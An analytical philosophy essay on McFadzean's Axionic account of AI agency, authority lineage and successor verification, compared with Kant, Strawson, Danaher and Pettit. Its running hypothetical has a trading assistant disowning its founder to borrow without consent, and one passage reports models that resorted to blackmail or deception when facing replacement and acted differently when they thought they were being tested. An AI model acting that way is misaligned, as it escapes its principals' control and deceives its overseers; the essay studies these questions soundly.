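
A system might act as if it recognised its makers' authority and later stop. McFadzean's Kernel Non-Simulability argument is that no system can keep acting this way through repeated changes to itself unless it has a real "kernel", the structure that makes its commitments binding.

Two assistants might both promise not to borrow and then go five years without borrowing. One consults the promise before each trade but is free to override it, so its commitment is advisory. The other's commitment is binding, so it can't select a trade that involves borrowing. Similarly, the rules of chess don't count moving a rook diagonally as a move, so it can't be a bad move.

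One might expect an ideal system to be able to bind itself to anything. McFadzean argues that this is impossible, using a diagonal argument, a kind of proof in which a statement refers to itself:

1. Suppose a system can turn every condition on its next state into a binding commitment.
2. Suppose also that binding is sound, so that if the next state satisfies a commitment, the condition in that commitment is true of that state.
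3. Construct a condition P* that is true of a state exactly when that state does not satisfy the commitment to P*. Call this commitment c*.
4. If the next state satisfies c*, then P* is true of it by soundness, and so it does not satisfy c*.
5. Therefore no next state can satisfy c*.

The commitment c* is like a promise to break that very promise, which a person can keep only by breaking it. A system that had to honour c* would have no permissible way to continue, so McFadzean concludes that binding must be partial, meaning that there are some conditions to which a coherent system cannot commit itself.

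The kernel predicate identifies states in which at least one condition does bind:

K(s) := ∃P. ownP(s, P) ≠ none

Here ownP(s, P) is the commitment the system makes when it adopts condition P in state s, and "none" means there is no such commitment. The theorem is that a system with reflective closure must satisfy K(s).

Suppose the assistant contains a simulation of a conscientious trader and acts on its advice. If the assistant can overrule the simulation, the simulated promises are advisory and the assistant lacks closure. If it can't, the promises constrain it, so it has a binding structure. McFadzean sees no third possibility. The result follows fairly directly from the definitions, because reflective closure already includes choosing by a binding endorsement.

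The theorem does not imply that systems without reflective closure are safe. McFadzean explicitly allows that dangerous AI systems may have no kernel, and that systems that never reflect on themselves may still do harm.

### Two identical successors

If authority depends on lineage, a perfect copy with the wrong lineage should have none. In January 2026, McFadzean and ChatGPT 5.2 tested a mechanism for enforcing this, to find out whether authority could pass to a replacement without anyone judging how closely it resembled the original. According to morningstar-daemon's *IX.1 — Authority Beyond Persistence*, authority had to be traceable to the predecessor's rules, open to audit, and revocable until the successor became active, and no step could rely on a judgment about behaviour.

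morningstar-daemon's *IX.2 — Authorized Succession Integrity (ASI)* describes four experiments, which the researchers had registered in advance. After a calibration test, they transferred authority to an authorised successor. It passed all at once, at a defined moment, and when a candidate's certificate was invalid the system stopped instead of activating it. In the next experiment they withdrew authorisation halfway through a transfer. The successor never gained authority, and the withdrawal did not need its cooperation.

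The rejected successor in the *Axionic Agency FAQ* comes from the last experiment, in which two candidates had identical internal states and behaviour. Each carried a certificate of provenance, a digital record of who had authorised it, with a signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The verifier has a list of keys that it trusts. morningstar-daemon's *Authority Without Identity* (2026) explains that the second candidate's certificate was cryptographically valid but traced back to the wrong source. The verifier rejected the second candidate for that reason alone, before it could act, while the first gained authority and carried out five steps.

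For the investment firm, this would mean that a replacement assistant signed with the rival's key could not take over, even if it would make exactly the same trades as the founder's own replacement. The experiment shows that software can apply such a rule, which is unsurprising for a verifier designed to check signatures. McFadzean and ChatGPT 5.2 state that the experiment does not establish resistance to impersonation or show that anyone can keep the keys safe, and they leave the defence of authority against adversaries to later experiments.

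### Removing the parts of an agent

The series also includes an attempt to build a small agent and find out which parts make it an agent. McFadzean and ChatGPT 5.2 set out the plan in a paper of 14 January 2026. According to morningstar-daemon's *VIII.1 — Constructing Reflective Sovereign Agency*, they treat agency as a "causal kind". A system counts as an agent only if its internal reasons affect what it does, so that it can't be described equally well as a mechanism without reasons. Plausible explanations aren't enough, because a system might produce them after it has already chosen.

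In this design, a system keeps a lasting record of its rules and commitments. Before each action, one component writes a justification that refers to this record, and another component translates the justification into a restriction on the available actions. A third component, the selector, picks from the remaining actions. The selector receives the restrictions but not the reasons for them. If the translation fails, the system stops.

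The researchers then removed one part at a time, a method called ablation. They counted a part as essential to agency only if the system collapsed without it. They took a gradual decline in performance as evidence that the part was not essential. For comparison, they specified a "null agent", which may have memory, learned responses and tools but has no lasting commitments apart from reward and no justifications that control its actions.

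morningstar-daemon's *VIII.6 — Necessary Conditions for Non-Reducible Agency* describes an early round of tests in which each of four removals led to collapse in all five runs. morningstar-daemon's *VIII.7 — Minimal Viable Reflective Sovereign Agency (MVRSA)* reports success rates, including results from a later task in which the system moved around a 5-by-5 grid, collecting, stamping and delivering items under rules that sometimes contradicted each other. The researchers counted a success rate of 10% or less, or an immediate halt, as collapse.

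| Part removed | Effect of the removal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% |
| Justification trace | Rules lose the reasoning that supports them | 0% |
| Reflection | The system can't revise its own commitments | 5–10% |
| Persistence | Commitments reset between episodes | About 10% |
| Semantic access | The system can't read what its rules mean | 0% |

In the last and most informative removal, the researchers replaced the conditions and effects of the rules with meaningless codes, but the system still had access to which rules had fired and when. The intact system succeeded in all 100 trials, registered a contradiction 90 times and made 10 repairs to its rules. The system with the coded rules carried out actions without trouble, but it succeeded in no trials and never registered a contradiction or tried a repair. McFadzean and ChatGPT 5.2 conclude that a system can act competently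 without understanding its rules, but can't detect from clashes alone that the rules are inconsistent.

They sum up their standard in the sentence "An agent is sovereign only if its reasons can stop it." They do not claim that the result applies to other architectures, or that the four parts are enough for agency in general. Some of the collapses follow from the design, since a system that must justify every action will stop when it loses the means to do so.

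In the ablation programme, an experimenter learns how a system works by removing its reasons. Under the fixed-point definition, the founder in the earlier example is an agent for the assistant because of what the assistant would lose by denying it, so her status can be established without examining her internal workings.

### Why infants count and animals do not

Two posts from 13 December 2025 assess animals and human infants by whether they can compare possible futures, treat those futures as their own and revise their preferences. Later that month, McFadzean and ChatGPT 5.2 used similar conditions to define a sovereign agent in *The Axionic Constitution*.

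*Sentience Without Sovereignty* argues that animals don't qualify as agents because their abilities only resemble the required ones. According to McFadzean, a rat at a fork in a maze replays the paths ahead one after another to navigate, but does not weigh them as alternative futures of its own. Crows and some mammals remember what happened, where and when. McFadzean counts this as a record of events, which doesn't require a sense of being the same individual over time.

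Infants do not compare futures or revise their values either, and a crow solves problems that a newborn cannot. morningstar-daemon's *The Emergent Sovereign* (2025) explains why McFadzean counts infants as agents anyway, by distinguishing having a capacity from exercising it. An adult under anaesthetic isn't weighing any options but is still an agent, because the machinery for doing so is intact. On this account, infants have the same machinery in an early form. They expect objects to go on existing when out of sight, they distinguish movements they cause from those they don't, and their preferences adapt as they develop. An animal's mind, by contrast, is supposed to be complete without ever acquiring the ability to compare futures or revise its values.

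On this reasoning, McFadzean places the start of agency at roughly 28 to 32 weeks of gestation, when the connections between the thalamus and the cortex are in place, and concludes that abortions before about 28 weeks do not affect an agent. Agency ends only when the underlying machinery is destroyed beyond recovery or when something erases or replaces the person's identity. Sleep, delirium and intellectual disability do not end it. The rule is not limited to humans, so an animal that acquired the full set of abilities would become an agent.

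The fixed-point definition does not obviously deliver these verdicts. Suppose the founder has a newborn daughter, who has authorised nothing. The assistant can probably predict her well enough without treating her as an agent, so it seems to lose nothing by denying her agency. An argument in morningstar-daemon's *The Axionic Constitution — Notes* might connect the two approaches. A system that claims agency or standing for itself while denying it to something with the same basic architecture makes an arbitrary exception, and McFadzean and ChatGPT 5.2 hold that this exception destroys the system's coherence. The *Constitution* extends protection to developing systems that preserve the kernel as they grow, which would cover the daughter. The same argument would seem to give standing to the rival trader, whom the fixed-point paper treats only as something to predict.

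## Does the argument from structural necessity succeed?

McFadzean designed the fixed-point definition so that a system like the investment assistant could not disown its founder by becoming cleverer than her. Whether the definition succeeds depends first on what the arrow in the formula means.

### Reading the arrow

According to the notes on *Agenthood as a Fixed Point (AFP)*, x is an agent at state s if and only if ¬Agent(s, x) ⇒ ¬RC(s). In elementary logic, the arrow stands for the material conditional, which is false only when the part before the arrow is true and the part after it is false. Read this way, "If it is Tuesday, the shop is shut" is false only if it is Tuesday and the shop is open, and it is true on every other day whether or not the shop is open.

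If McFadzean's arrow works like this, there are four cases to check. The definition holds when the second and third columns agree:

| Is the system coherent? | Is x an agent for it? | Is "¬Agent ⇒ ¬RC" true? | Does the definition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |

Only the last row fails, so the definition is equivalent to "Agent(s, x) or RC(s)". A coherent assistant satisfies it whether or not it calls the founder or the calendar program an agent, but an incoherent assistant can satisfy it only by calling everything an agent, including the office stapler.

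The same reading fails to distinguish the founder from the rival trader. The condition for being presupposed for authorization has the same form, ¬Agent(s, x) ⇒ ¬ValidAuthorizationLineage(s). Once the assistant counts the rival as an agent, the part before the arrow is false, so the condition holds automatically. The main theorem then implies that the rival is sovereign, although the notes explicitly deny standing to adversaries.

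McFadzean presumably means something stronger. According to the notes, refusing to treat x as an agent "renders" the system incoherent, so the arrow must concern what would happen if the system refused. To work out what would happen, we need to know how a system's coherence depends on everything it recognises as an agent.

### Two trustees

Let S be the set of things a system recognises as agents. Call S stable if the system is coherent when it recognises exactly the members of S, and removing any one of them would break that coherence. This keeps the idea of a fixed point, because a system that reviewed the members of a stable set one at a time would leave the set unchanged.

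The repaired definition works for the original firm. If we ignore the rival, the assistant's authority depends only on the founder, so the only stable set contains just the founder.

Now suppose she retires and appoints two trustees, Ada and Ben, either of whom can authorise the trading without the other. The assistant stays coherent as long as it recognises at least one of them.

| Whom the assistant recognises | Coherent? | Who could be removed safely? | Stable? |
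|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | | No |
| Ada | Yes | Nobody | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | Nobody | Yes |
| Ada and Ben | Yes | Either one | No |

The definition now gives two answers and lets the assistant choose between them. Neither answer is that both trustees are agents, as most people would say. If Ben forbids borrowing and Ada allows it, the assistant can recognise Ada as an agent, dismiss Ben as a bundle of heuristics and remain coherent, which McFadzean wanted to make impossible.

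If trading required both signatures, {Ada, Ben} would be the only stable set. More generally, as long as recognising extra agents never makes a system incoherent, the system has a single stable set only when the individuals it cannot do without are enough by themselves. That condition fails here because the assistant can do without either Ada or Ben. We could count everyone who belongs to at least one stable set as an agent. This would restore both trustees, but Ben would then be an agent even though the assistant could drop him without harm.

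A different remedy might come from the argument against arbitrary exceptions in morningstar-daemon's notes on *The Axionic Constitution*. If a system must not favour itself over something with the same architecture, perhaps it must not favour Ada over Ben either, and the assistant would have to recognise both. But it would also have to recognise everyone else on earth, and people's status would then depend on how they are built, not on reflective necessity alone.

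### When the best model has no goals in it

McFadzean argues that better models can never end anyone's agent status, because reflective coherence already requires epistemic integrity. But requiring good models does not guarantee that they will describe the founder as an agent.

Suppose a model that treats the founder as pursuing goals gives a probability of 0.8 to each thing she does, and a new mechanical model of her habits gives 0.95. Their logarithmic scores are −0.22 and −0.05, a gap of 0.17. If the tolerance is 0.1 because a trade could ruin the firm, the assistant may no longer rely on the model with goals. If the mechanical model also implies that she is not an agent, the assistant cannot be coherent, because it must deny her agency to keep its epistemic integrity and affirm it to keep its lineage.

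The obvious reply is to deny that a mechanical model implies anything about agency. The assistant can then use the new model to forecast what the founder will do and still count her permission as permission. This protects her status only because it separates status from prediction, so epistemic integrity contributes nothing to the protection. The rival trader is not protected, because the assistant has to treat the rival as an agent only while goals predict the rival's behaviour best. A mechanical model that predicted it better could end the rival's agent status.

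New evidence should also sometimes be able to revoke the agent status of someone in the lineage. The assistant might learn that a client whose consent it relied on was a program filling in forms for a fraudster. It should then remove that client from the list, but a rule that no discovery can revoke agent status would prevent it from correcting the mistake. McFadzean therefore has to distinguish between discovering that an authoriser was never genuine and discovering how a genuine authoriser's mind works. That requires an account of what makes an authoriser genuine, which the fixed-point definition doesn't provide.

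### What the theorem adds

The notes define a sovereign agent as one in the authorization lineage, but a table in them describes sovereign agents as those whose agency is presupposed for authorization. If the two descriptions mean the same thing, the main theorem, that agents presupposed for authorization are sovereign, only repeats the definition.

If "sovereign" meant having a continuing say in what the system does, the theorem would be informative but doubtful. Suppose a woman buys a house. Her right to live there depends on the seller having been an agent who could consent to the sale, so she cannot deny the seller's agency without undermining her own title. The seller still has no further say over the house. There is nothing wrong with the buyer's position, but the reasoning in McFadzean's proof sketch implies that it is incoherent, because she relies on the seller's agency to justify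 it and denies the seller any standing in the matter.

The founder differs from the seller because she delegated the trading and can take it back. Her continuing authority comes from the terms on which she authorised the assistant, and the theorem's premises do not include such terms.

### The judge's needs and the agent's reasons

The Axionic series also contains an account of agency that fits badly with the claim that reflective necessity alone determines agency. In *Constructing Reflective Sovereign Agency*, McFadzean (2026) makes agent status depend on whether a system's own reasons control what it does, and that does not vary with who is judging the system.

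The two accounts can imply opposite conclusions about whether someone is an agent. Suppose psychologists discover that the founder makes up her reasons after she has decided, and that she would make the same decisions without them. By the causal account she is not an agent, but by the fixed-point definition she still is, because the assistant's authority depends on her. The causal account also gives the assistant a more careful version of the excuse McFadzean wanted to rule out. Instead of calling the founder a bundle of heuristics, the assistant could say that her reasons don't cause her decisions.

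McFadzean could keep both accounts by using them to answer different questions, as the notes on the fixed-point paper suggest. According to those notes, the earlier argument about the kernel establishes that agency must be real, and the fixed-point argument establishes who must be treated as an agent. *Axions as a Type of Agency* likewise defines an Axion without mentioning anyone who judges it. Internal causes would then determine what an agent is, and reflective necessity would determine whom a system has to recognise. But McFadzean would have to accept that "solely by reflective necessity" is true of recognition and false of agenthood.

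### Kant and the idea of freedom

Arguments like McFadzean's have a long history, and philosophers call them transcendental arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* entry, they usually start from something a sceptic accepts, such as the fact that we have experiences or make choices, and try to show that this would be impossible without something the sceptic doubts.

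Immanuel Kant used an argument of this kind in the third section of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). People deciding what to do cannot regard outside causes as having already made the decision for them. Kant concluded that any being that can act only under the idea of freedom is really free from a practical point of view, meaning that the same laws apply to it as if somebody had proved its freedom.

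In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) sets out how Kant gets from freedom to morality. The will is a kind of cause, and causes operate according to laws, so the will must have a law. A free will cannot take its law from anything outside itself. If the law doesn't depend on any other law, all it can require is that people act on principles that could be laws for everyone. This is the categorical imperative, Kant's basic principle of morality.

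Few commentators think the argument succeeds. Karl Ameriks compares it to a shipwreck and Paul Guyer to a train wreck. *Some Hope for Kant's Groundwork III* distinguishes two claims Kant was trying to establish: that we are free enough for the moral law to apply to us, and that such a law can command us.

The usual objection to Kant's argument for freedom is that we might have to assume we are free without being free. The corridor planner offers a small-scale analogy. Before it outputs a move, it treats every move the walls allow as open and computes where each would lead, although its program and inputs already determine the result. Kant could reply that the planner has no ideas at all, including the idea of freedom. He also accepted that freedom remains doubtful in theory, but claimed that this doubt makes no difference to someone who has to decide what to do.

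Even if Kant is right, his argument concerns what people must assume about themselves. A trader deciding whether to buy shares has to regard the decision as open, but can easily regard the seller as a machine. Inferring someone else's agency from one's own takes a further step. Kant's step was to hold that whatever follows from being rational must hold for every rational being, while McFadzean's is that the assistant's authority came from the founder.

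### Shmagents

Korsgaard defends constitutivism, the view that some requirements bind us because nothing would count as acting without them. In her simplest example, a person who merely wants to be healthy has not yet committed to anything, but a person who wills to be healthy has set out to bring it about, which includes taking the necessary means. If exercise is necessary, that person has to exercise. Kant thought this requirement got its force from the desire for health, but Korsgaard argues that it comes from the nature of willing, and that the categorical imperative has the same source. People can still violate both requirements, as someone who wills to be healthy violates the first by skipping exercise.

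Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines someone who agrees that nobody can be an agent without meeting these standards, but doesn't care. They are happy to be a "shmagent", who is as similar to an agent as possible without meeting the standards. Someone who ignores the rules of chess is not playing chess, but this matters only if there is a reason to play chess rather than some similar game. Enoch concludes that constitutivists need to give us a reason to be agents, and that they can't derive it from what agency is.

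A popular reply is that nobody can opt out of agency, because anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) agrees that philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection, but adds that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* replies more simply that constitutivists don't need a reason to be an agent. A hungry person has a reason to eat without needing a reason to be a creature that gets hungry. In the same way, being an agent could give people reasons even if they had no reason to be one.

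Enoch's question also applies to McFadzean, since we can ask why a system should be reflectively coherent in the Axionic sense. A second trading assistant might forecast well, keep its plans consistent and never consider where its authority comes from. It would have no valid lineage, so it would be incoherent by McFadzean's standard, but it would still be very profitable.

McFadzean (2025), in *Reflective Stability and the Sovereign Kernel*, gives an answer similar to the claim that nobody can opt out. A system with a kernel can evaluate a change to itself only if the kernel would survive it. A change that would destroy the kernel gets no value, high or low, so the system cannot choose it. *Axionic Agency — Interlude III* (2025) describes the framework in similar terms and claims that it makes disenfranchising people for incompetence undefinable, not just unattractive.

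This may stop a system that has a kernel from choosing to give it up, but it doesn't stop engineers from building a system without a kernel, or a fault from damaging an existing one. The reply has some force against Enoch's shmagent because human beings can hardly stop being agents, whereas the people who build trading assistants can choose which kind to build. The founder has an excellent reason to want the kind that recognises her, but that reason is her interest in keeping control of her money and has little to do with coherence.

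### Having to believe something

Barry Stroud's "Transcendental Arguments" (1968) contains the objection that bears most directly on agent status. Stroud argued that if a philosopher claims language would be impossible unless some claim were true, a sceptic can always reply that language is possible as long as we believe the claim, whether or not it is true.

Davidson's later argument about other minds faces this objection. He held that one creature could not have thoughts unless there were others, because a thought gets its content partly from how somebody else's responses match the thinker's responses to the same things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a critic can reply that robots could supply the matching responses just as well as people.

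The assistant's position is similar. Suppose the founder dies, and a script she wrote keeps sending "continue" on the first of every month. The assistant doesn't know this and keeps recognising the sender as an agent. Its plans and commitments fit together as well as before, because they required only its belief that the sender was an agent.

McFadzean could insist that the lineage must really be valid. If so, the assistant lost its authority when the founder died, whatever it believed, and a valid lineage does imply a real authoriser. But the assistant can't use this to find out whether the sender is an agent, because it would first have to know that the lineage was valid. Similarly, a shopkeeper can't find out whether a banknote came from the central bank by assuming that it is genuine, even though all genuine banknotes do.

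Alternatively, McFadzean could say that being an agent for the assistant means being something the assistant must recognise, which would leave no gap between belief and truth. Stroud also considered this kind of answer. He pointed out that if reality is simply however we must think of it, the sceptic has already lost and the transcendental argument is unnecessary. This answer would also mean that the dead founder's script was an agent for the assistant.

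Stroud's objection is disputed. He accepted that one way of thinking can require another, but critics say he never explained why such connections are easier to establish than connections between our thoughts and the world. Schüz's *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments* challenges the consensus that only arguments about what we must believe can succeed.

An argument about what we must believe can still be useful, especially in ethics. Many philosophers doubt that moral claims describe facts independent of us. If they are right, showing that we have to accept a moral claim may be the strongest argument possible for it. McFadzean's argument is therefore more likely to succeed for standing than for agenthood. A system that has to believe someone is an agent may still be wrong, as it is about the script, but there may be no further fact about standing to discover once a system has to let someone's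 consent count.

### Resentment and prediction

The closest precedent for separating standing from prediction is P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much by accident as out of contempt, but you will resent it much more if it was contempt. Strawson called feelings such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness participant attitudes, because they belong to ordinary relationships between people. He contrasted them with the objective attitude of seeing a person as something to manage, treat or train. You can fight or even negotiate with someone you see this way, but you can't reason with them.

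Strawson wanted to know whether people should give up resentment if determinism is true and earlier causes fix everything that anyone does. He looked at what makes people give it up in practice. "He was pushed" excuses one injury and leaves the person open to resentment for other injuries. Being a child or having a severe delusion is a reason to see the person differently altogether, which Strawson called taking the objective attitude. Determinism doesn't imply that everyone has been pushed, or that everyone is a child or deluded. Strawson argued that when people take the objective attitude to somebody, it is never because they have concluded that the behaviour had causes.

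It follows that predicting someone perfectly is not in itself a reason to stop treating them as a participant. Strawson also observed that we can look at ordinary adults objectively for a while, out of curiosity, as an aid to policy or as a rest from the strain of dealing with them. Similarly, an assistant may be able to forecast all the founder's decisions, but her consent still matters, so it has to ask her.

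However, Strawson and McFadzean draw the line in different places. For Strawson, people lose their place in ordinary relationships because of something about them, such as a delusion, which others can often detect from their behaviour. Their place doesn't depend on authorisation, so the founder can resent the rival trader for cheating even though the rival never authorised anything. Strawson also allowed for intermediate cases, such as a growing child whose parents treat them as more and more responsible, while the fixed-point definition requires a yes or a no.

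Strawson and McFadzean also rely on different kinds of necessity. Strawson thought that giving up the participant attitudes entirely was practically inconceivable for human beings, because our commitment to relationships is part of our nature. He held that this commitment as a whole neither needs nor permits an external justification, and that if we could choose whether to keep it, we would have to weigh the gains and losses to human life. None of this applies to an assistant that doesn't share human nature, so McFadzean needs an argument from coherence instead.

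### What a claim to authority commits a system to

The strongest version of the argument that survives these objections is short:

1. The assistant justifies its trading by the founder's authorization.
2. Only an agent can authorise anyone to trade.
3. The assistant therefore cannot consistently keep this justification and deny that the founder was an agent when she gave the authorization.

This argument doesn't depend on a special notion of coherence, and it rebuts the excuse that prompted McFadzean's definition. The assistant that dismissed the founder as a bundle of heuristics concluded that it no longer needed anyone's consent to borrow. But if the founder can't give consent, she never consented to the trading either. The assistant would therefore have to stop trading, and it certainly couldn't start borrowing.

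The argument doesn't determine which of the assistant's two beliefs it should give up. The assistant could decide that the founder is not an agent and shut itself down, or it could look for another source of authority, as it could with Ada and Ben. To protect both trustees, its designers would have to make it recognise everyone whose authorization it has relied on, not just as many as it needs.

The assistant also has to be able to tell who can authorise it. If a letter appoints a third trustee, the assistant must find out whether the trustee is a person or a program before it relies on their permission. For that it needs ordinary evidence about the trustee's behaviour, workings and origin. Someone can accept the three-step argument as it stands whether they think agency consists in behaviour, planning or self-maintenance. The argument shows whom the assistant must recognise, given the authority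 the assistant claims, but not what makes the founder an agent.

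## What speaks for keeping behaviour as the test of agency?

People judge one another largely by behaviour. They accept a colleague's promise without first looking inside the colleague's head for a world model or a search over plans. An assistant that had to find out whether a new trustee was a person or a program would probably also start with behaviour, by writing to the trustee and reading the replies. Defenders of behaviour as the test of agency think this practice is sound and that machines should be judged the same way.

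### Turing's courtesy

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested testing machines with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. A year earlier the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that someone thinks is to be that person. In practice people assume, as a courtesy, that everyone thinks, and Turing proposed extending the courtesy to a machine that could keep up its side of a conversation.

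Armstrong and Mindermann show that choices alone never settle what somebody wants, because different combinations of planner and reward can produce the same choices. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) points out that people face this problem with each other too, and that they still make agreements and form lasting relationships. If the ambiguity ruled out behaviour as evidence of agency in machines, it would rule it out for other people as well.

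Chai and Railton add that sharing a physiology and a course of development helps people interpret each other, and that AI systems lack both. Someone judging a colleague therefore has more evidence than the colleague's conduct. But this extra evidence is limited, because each person directly knows only their own mind and has to generalise from that single case.

### Ethical behaviourism

In 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a human-like face, and critics called it a publicity stunt. John Danaher (2020), in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, argues that a robot's performance can still be enough for moral status, which sets ethical limits on how others may treat it. On his view, if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that people agree has moral status, they should give the robot the same status. A robot that never fidgets or sweats could still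 qualify.

Danaher calls this view ethical behaviourism, and it is a claim about evidence. He allows that an inner property, such as the capacity to feel pain, may be what gives a being its status. But nobody can observe such a property directly, so people have to infer it from behaviour. This is more modest than Dennett's claim that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer. Someone who applied Danaher's view to agency could accept that agency consists in planning and still treat behaviour as the best evidence of it.

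Danaher uses "behaviour" broadly, for any pattern that outsiders can observe, including activity in the brain. By this definition, reading the code of the two corridor programs would count as observing their behaviour, and the programs would therefore behave differently. The broad definition makes ethical behaviourism easier to defend, but it also admits much of the internal evidence that supporters of structural tests want to use. Their main disagreement with Danaher is over his further claim that outward conduct takes priority over internal evidence.

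His reason is that researchers learn from behaviour what internal activity means. Neuroscientists link a pattern of brain activity to pleasure by asking people in a scanner how they feel. Similarly, researchers look for world models and search processes in systems that already seem to plan.

A structural test could contradict long experience of someone's conduct. In one of Danaher's examples, doctors discover that a person's spouse of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based biology. The spouse is as loving as ever, and Danaher thinks it would be cruel to deny them the moral status they had before the test. Closer to Truth's *Behaviourism's Revenge* raises the possibility that, in a similar conflict about consciousness, we could revise the theory to fit the beings' sophisticated behaviour.

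However, people can come to trust a test over the judgments they first used to calibrate it. The first thermometers had to agree roughly with how hot things felt. But if you hold one hand in iced water and the other in hot water, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. People now trust the thermometer over their hands, partly because physiology explains why the hands disagree. A structural test of agency could earn similar trust by explaining why behaviour misleads people in particular cases. No structural test has yet done this across a wide range of systems, which is a reason to give behaviour priority for now.

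Another argument for behaviour is political. If nobody can check a criterion from outside, people can use it to exclude anyone. Slave owners dealt every day with people who reasoned, bargained and made plans, and denied their standing anyway. Danaher thinks the lesson of history may be that overlooking behavioural equivalence was wrong and would be wrong again. The investment assistant that dismissed its founder as a bundle of heuristics made a similar mistake, because nothing she said or did could have changed its verdict.

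Behavioural tests can exclude people too, such as a completely paralysed patient. Danaher avoids this by making equivalent behaviour sufficient but not necessary for moral status. His test therefore can't show that anything lacks moral status, even a stapler, and a version for agency couldn't show that a stapler is not an agent.

### The gaming problem

Danaher states his view as a rule of consistency. If people ascribe pain to dogs because they yelp and recoil, and a robot does the same, people must either ascribe pain to the robot or reconsider relying on those signs. The second option matters when two things show the same signs for different reasons.

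The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls one version of this difficulty the gaming problem. A language model that shows signs of sentience may be sentient, or it may have learned how to persuade people that it is. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* explains that such models learn to continue a text fittingly by training on enormous amounts of human writing, which is why their signs of sentience are ambiguous. The problem came to public attention when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, concluded that a language model might have feelings.

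Many signs of agency are weak evidence when they come from a model trained on human writing. That writing is full of people saying what they want, weighing options, making promises and refusing orders, and a model can learn to produce such sentences whether or not it wants or weighs anything.

Suppose that one system in ten is an agent and that 90% of agents talk convincingly about their plans. If only 1% of other systems do so, convincing talk raises the probability that a system is an agent from 10% to

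0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 91%

If training on human text makes 90% of the other systems talk that way too, the probability of agency stays at 10%. The same words are evidence of agency only in the first case.

Michael Hauskeller raised a related objection, arguing that if a robot's programming explains its behaviour, there is no good reason to think the behaviour expresses anything. Danaher replies that breeding and genetic engineering also involve design, and that nobody would deny a genetically enhanced baby its moral status. This is a good answer to the claim that design disqualifies a system, but it does not address the gaming problem, which arises when the design process rewards a system for producing the signs that observers look for.

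Danaher's reply to the charge of deception is more relevant. Suppose a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg, and you suspect a lie. The next day you see the friend running and jumping, and you learn that nobody else has heard about the leg. You have exposed the deception, but only by observing more behaviour. If the friend had limped everywhere and complained to everyone, you would have had no reason to doubt it. Danaher concludes that people should test a robot's performance for consistency in the same way.

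Observing a friend repeatedly can show whether they are pretending, because pretending takes effort and people tend to stop when they think nobody is watching. A language model that learned to talk like a person in every conversation has no pretence to drop, so its hundredth conversation has the same explanation as its first and adds little evidence.

A consistency check can sometimes still expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, if the tester can disguise the test. Anthropic placed 16 language models from several developers in simulated companies and gave them harmless objectives. When their goals were threatened or they faced replacement, some resorted to blackmail or deception, and their behaviour depended partly on whether they took the situation to be a test.

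The gaming problem also affects what a system says more than what it achieves. A system that can't play chess can still say that it wants to win, but it can't regularly beat strong opponents in new positions. Similarly, a system that finds its way through unfamiliar mazes isn't just imitating success. Such results show that a system can steer towards a goal, though not that it plans. Nobody knows of a task that only a sentient being could complete, so in this respect agency is easier to test than sentience.

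*Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), a critique of the theory, argues that its strongest version relies on inference to the best explanation, where people should ascribe an inner property to a robot when that property best explains its behaviour. But then the robot's history matters too. Pain is the best explanation of a newborn's cry partly because nobody taught the newborn to cry. If a model has processed millions of descriptions of pain, that training could explain its behaviour instead. People still have to explain the behaviour, but they need to know about a system's training and workings to choose between explanations. Danaher's reply to the gaming problem therefore succeeds only if people look beyond outward conduct.

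### Engaging with a system

Observers can also talk to a system and hold it to what it says. Philip Pettit's *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014) distinguishes evidence of how a system interacts with its impersonal environment from evidence of how it interacts with others. Both kinds may help to show that an individual person is an agent, but Pettit holds that in practice only the second can establish that a group is one. A company's rising output might be the combined effect of many employees pursuing their own ends. That kind of explanation is harder to give if the company signs a contract, answers a complaint about a breach and then changes its conduct.

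Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency. The group must pursue its purposes flexibly, its members must acquiesce, they must authorise a voice to speak for the group and construct that voice, and the group must be able to commit itself. Constructing a voice can be difficult even for a small group. Suppose three trustees agree that the firm should take out a loan only if the loan is both legal and affordable, and then vote:

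| | Is it legal? | Is it affordable? | Should the firm borrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each trustee's are consistent. A lender who notices this can ask the trustees to explain the inconsistency. If they revise an answer and act on the revision from then on, the lender has evidence that the group can form a settled view. If they only report each new vote, nobody can rely on what the group says.

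Holding a group to its word is still a behavioural test, but a demanding one, because the other party can raise objections that the group did not expect. It also means taking what Strawson called a participant attitude towards the group. A language model could pass a short version of the test by apologising for a contradiction, then repeat the contradiction an hour later, so the observer has to check whether commitments affect later conduct.

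Chai and Railton note that the law already holds companies to account, for instance by fining them or breaking them up, without supposing that a company has a unified psyche. They think it could treat AI agents in much the same way. Their criterion for being an agent, however, concerns a system's internal architecture. It consists of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees:

1. representing its surroundings, its own state and its possible actions
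2. having goals and using its resources to pursue them
3. estimating the value of possible actions
4. choosing and starting actions on that basis
5. planning sequences of actions and monitoring its progress
6. learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
7. doing all this without outside control

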